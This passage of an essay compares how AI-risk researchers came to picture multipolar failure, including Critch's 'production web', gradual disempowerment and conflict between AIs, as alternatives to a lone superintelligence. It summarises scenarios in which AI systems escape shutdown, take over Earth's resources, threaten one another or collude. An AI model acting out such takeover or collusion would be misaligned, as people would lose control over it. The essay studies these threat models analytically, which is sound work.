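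Christiano also writes that if takeoff were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the "caricature", because companies would have no time to deploy AI widely. The same basic problems would then arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world. This is unusually good evidence that beliefs about takeoff affect which picture people hold, because his training, friends and employer are the same in both cases and only the speed differs. However, he is predicting his own thinking, and he could be wrong.

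His background should have made him likely to accept the picture of a lone superintelligence. He had a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Berkeley, had worked with MIRI on its kind of mathematics and had advised Open Philanthropy. He was at OpenAI when he published the essay. Unlike Drexler, he encountered the founders' ideas early in his career. His case therefore counts strongly against a purely social explanation, and against the idea that single-agent mathematics leads people to expect a single winner. His technical research still focused on getting one model to do what people intend, for the reasons he gave in his exchange with Critch.

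### Companies that nobody can stop

Critch's stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted in 2021, have even less of a villain. In the main one, software firms sell a management assistant so good that managers automate their own jobs. Companies that hold back lose business. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction and robots, until they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this group the production web. Its members stop using ordinary money because human-run banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they need to follow what is happening. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it almost impossible to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The companies gradually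 use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but everyone still dies. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the strict countries loosen theirs. Critch calls the cause a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

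Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, she catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Someone who wanted to keep her away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's plans than to distract her. He thinks the same may be true of the production web. If a government shuts down or fixes one company, another takes over its role, so it may be more effective to reduce the pressure to compete.

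The variations illustrate this idea but don't show that it is true, since Critch gave them all the same ending. Christiano objected that well-aligned AI managers would warn their owners. Drexler's work suggests another objection. He expected competition to push armies and firms to give AI control over tactics, where speed matters most. He thought leaders would have much less reason to hand over strategy, because the stakes are higher, there is more time and people can judge the advice they get. Critch's boards hand over strategy as well. Much of the disagreement is about how often boards that take time to think will lose to boards that don't.

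Critch also wrote a fast version. A company releases software for building automated traders that make deals in a new digital currency. Five of these traders are running by day 30, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. In the second year, three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day.

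At that rate the number of factories multiplies by six every day until materials run short. A trader with a week's head start would have about 280,000 (6⁷) times as many factories as its rivals. In the story one of the three expands faster than the others, but they divide the planet to avoid a fight. This is believable if they started within hours of each other, but much less so if one had a week's lead. Critch took no position on how fast events could really move. He granted that a singleton could build such factories too, but thought competition made them more likely.

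Critch has a doctorate in mathematics, had worked at MIRI and knew the founders. The title page of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists his employer in 2020 as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy, also a funder of MIRI, had helped to start. He didn't rule out a fast takeoff, but none of this made him focus on a lone superintelligence.

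But he thought that hardly anyone who worked technically on AI catastrophe also worked technically on processes involving many agents, which may explain his colleagues' choices. The people warning about such processes came mostly from the humanities and social sciences. He lists some exceptions, including Yudkowsky, whose *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about how societies get stuck in arrangements that serve them badly. Yudkowsky evidently understood the problem, so ignorance of it can't be why he put a single AI at the centre of AI risk.

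### Threats as the worst case

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is a 2019 research agenda on preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems. It draws on game theory, international relations and machine learning. The Center's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, first issued it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to prevent s-risks, which it defines as risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. It believes some of the largest come from strategic threats. An AI might threaten to create enormous suffering to win concessions from someone who wants to prevent it, and might then carry out the threat. Such threats require at least two parties, so a lone AI that has already won would have no one to threaten, though it could still cause suffering for other reasons.

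The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda includes a comment, apparently by the agenda's author, on why two well-informed parties might fight even though they could divide what they are fighting over. This can happen when one party is growing stronger and can't make a promise that the other believes.

Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 in the fighting, so each expects 40. An even split would give each 50. But suppose the first AI's chance of winning will rise to 80% next year. It will then expect 70 from a war, so it will have no reason to keep to an even split. The second AI could then get at most 30, so it does better by attacking now and expecting 40, although both would prefer a split they could rely on.

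Neither AI has made a mistake, and greater intelligence would help only if it gave the stronger one a way to bind itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers designing AI systems to be more cooperative one of the most promising ways to reduce these risks. It argues that this would be good for anyone who cares about the long-run future, whether or not they share its concern with suffering.

The agenda's main author, Jesse Clifton, trained as a statistician. The organisation developed in Switzerland and Germany, with donors largely separate from MIRI's. In its 2014 essay on AI and suffering, it expected a soft takeoff, and the agenda makes most sense if several AIs have comparable power. The Center's example is evidence against the idea that worst-case reasoning naturally leads people to picture a lone AI. People who fear extinction above all may see one hostile AI as the worst case, but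 those who fear suffering may think two AIs threatening each other would be worse.

It also gives the social explanation some support, because a group with its own founders and money developed a different picture. The donors probably weren't the original cause, though. People who already worried about suffering seem to have built the organisation and attracted money from others who shared that concern.

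### Losing control without a takeover

By 2025 this kind of work had become easier to find. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever tries to seize it. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

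If AI does the work, firms no longer need employees, and a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits, much as some states fund themselves with oil. Fixing one part of the system makes people depend more on another. For instance, if the state replaced lost wages with payments to everyone, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People might get richer at first, even as their share of power shrank, but later be unable to afford land or energy. All this could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

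Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, praises the point that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a peaceful loss of power might be good from an impartial point of view, a position close to Moravec's.

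The most developed objection comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, technology drives everything, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He points out that people act on what they expect. A rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, if people expect AI to take over soon, their reactions could set off mass movements and conflicts long before any AI is able to take over.

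Jedlička is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution, and they argue that AI would weaken all of them. His argument about timing is stronger. Workers can bring an economy to a halt while it still depends on their labour, and they may decide to do so when they see that it soon won't. Acting that early could lead to a better outcome than Kulveit and colleagues fear, or to a violent conflict that their account leaves out.

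Kulveit had worked at Bostrom's institute, and David Krueger, another of the paper's six authors, wrote ARCHES with Critch. The paper assumes steady progress without sudden jumps. Here too, people close to the founders who held a different view of takeoff arrived at a different picture of AI risk.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers the field more broadly. It divides failures into three kinds: AIs that want the same thing may fail to coordinate, AIs with different goals may fight, and AIs may collude when people need them to compete. It also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including hidden information, networks through which problems spread, and the emergence of a new agent from a group of simpler ones. No detailed rebuttal seems to have appeared, though Kosoy's older argument for leaving the problem to aligned AIs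 applies here too.

Clifton and Kulveit were among the 44 people who wrote the report, along with multi-agent researchers from DeepMind and game theorists such as Vincent Conitzer and Michael Wellman. In 2021 Critch had complained that hardly anyone belonged to both groups, and four years later the two groups were writing together. The Cooperative AI Foundation, whose main backer wants to reduce conflict involving AI, published the report. This fits the idea that training and money affect what people study. It is weaker evidence of what any of the 44 expect to happen, because a researcher can list the risks of many AIs without thinking that many AIs will share power.

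### Six cases and five causes

The table shows how far each proposed cause was present in each case, with Yudkowsky added for contrast. Some entries are judgement calls, especially for the larger groups.

| Case | Fast takeoff in one project | Expected or wanted a singleton | Single-agent mathematics | Worst-case reasoning | Ties to the founders and their funders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
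| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Was a founder |
| Drexler | Fast perhaps, but spread out | Not a single machine | Knew it, thought it misleading | Partly | Strong |
| Christiano | No | No | Yes | Partly | Strong |
| Critch | Speed left open, many agents likely | No | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Mostly no | Unclear | Some, plus game theory | Yes | Weak |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | Mixed | Partly | Fairly strong |
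| Hammond and colleagues | Not assumed | Not assumed | Much game theory | Partly | Mixed |

The last column is the clearest evidence against a purely social explanation, since Drexler, Christiano and Critch all had strong ties to the founders and still rejected the lone superintelligence as their main picture. The mathematics column has two clear exceptions, Christiano and Critch, and the worst-case column also has two, Critch and the Center. Merely knowing the concept of a singleton, which Bostrom introduced, can't have mattered much either, since Drexler worked at Bostrom's institute.

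None of the six cases relies on a fast takeoff inside one project. We would expect this if belief in such a takeoff were the main cause of the standard picture, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because expecting all the growth to happen in one project already comes close to assuming a single winner. Speed alone is a fairer test, and its results are mixed. Christiano thought a fast enough takeoff would bring him closer to the standard picture, whereas Drexler and Critch still described many systems even when they imagined very rapid change.

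Six cases are too few to separate five causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The cases also aren't independent. Krueger, Clifton and Kulveit each contributed to two of the works discussed here, and most of these researchers read and commented on one another's drafts.

People also choose where they work, and Bostrom's institute and Open Philanthropy both deliberately supported some dissenters. A dissenter's presence at such a place shows that it tolerated dissent, but it may still have influenced everyone else. The table also leaves out people who disagreed and left the field.

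All six cases also date from 2019 or later, when several companies were already competing to build AI and interest in other scenarios was growing, so they can't show why such views were rare in 2005. Hanson is the obvious comparison for that period, but he differed from Yudkowsky in training, employment, attitude to singletons and view of takeoff, and any of these could explain why he disagreed.
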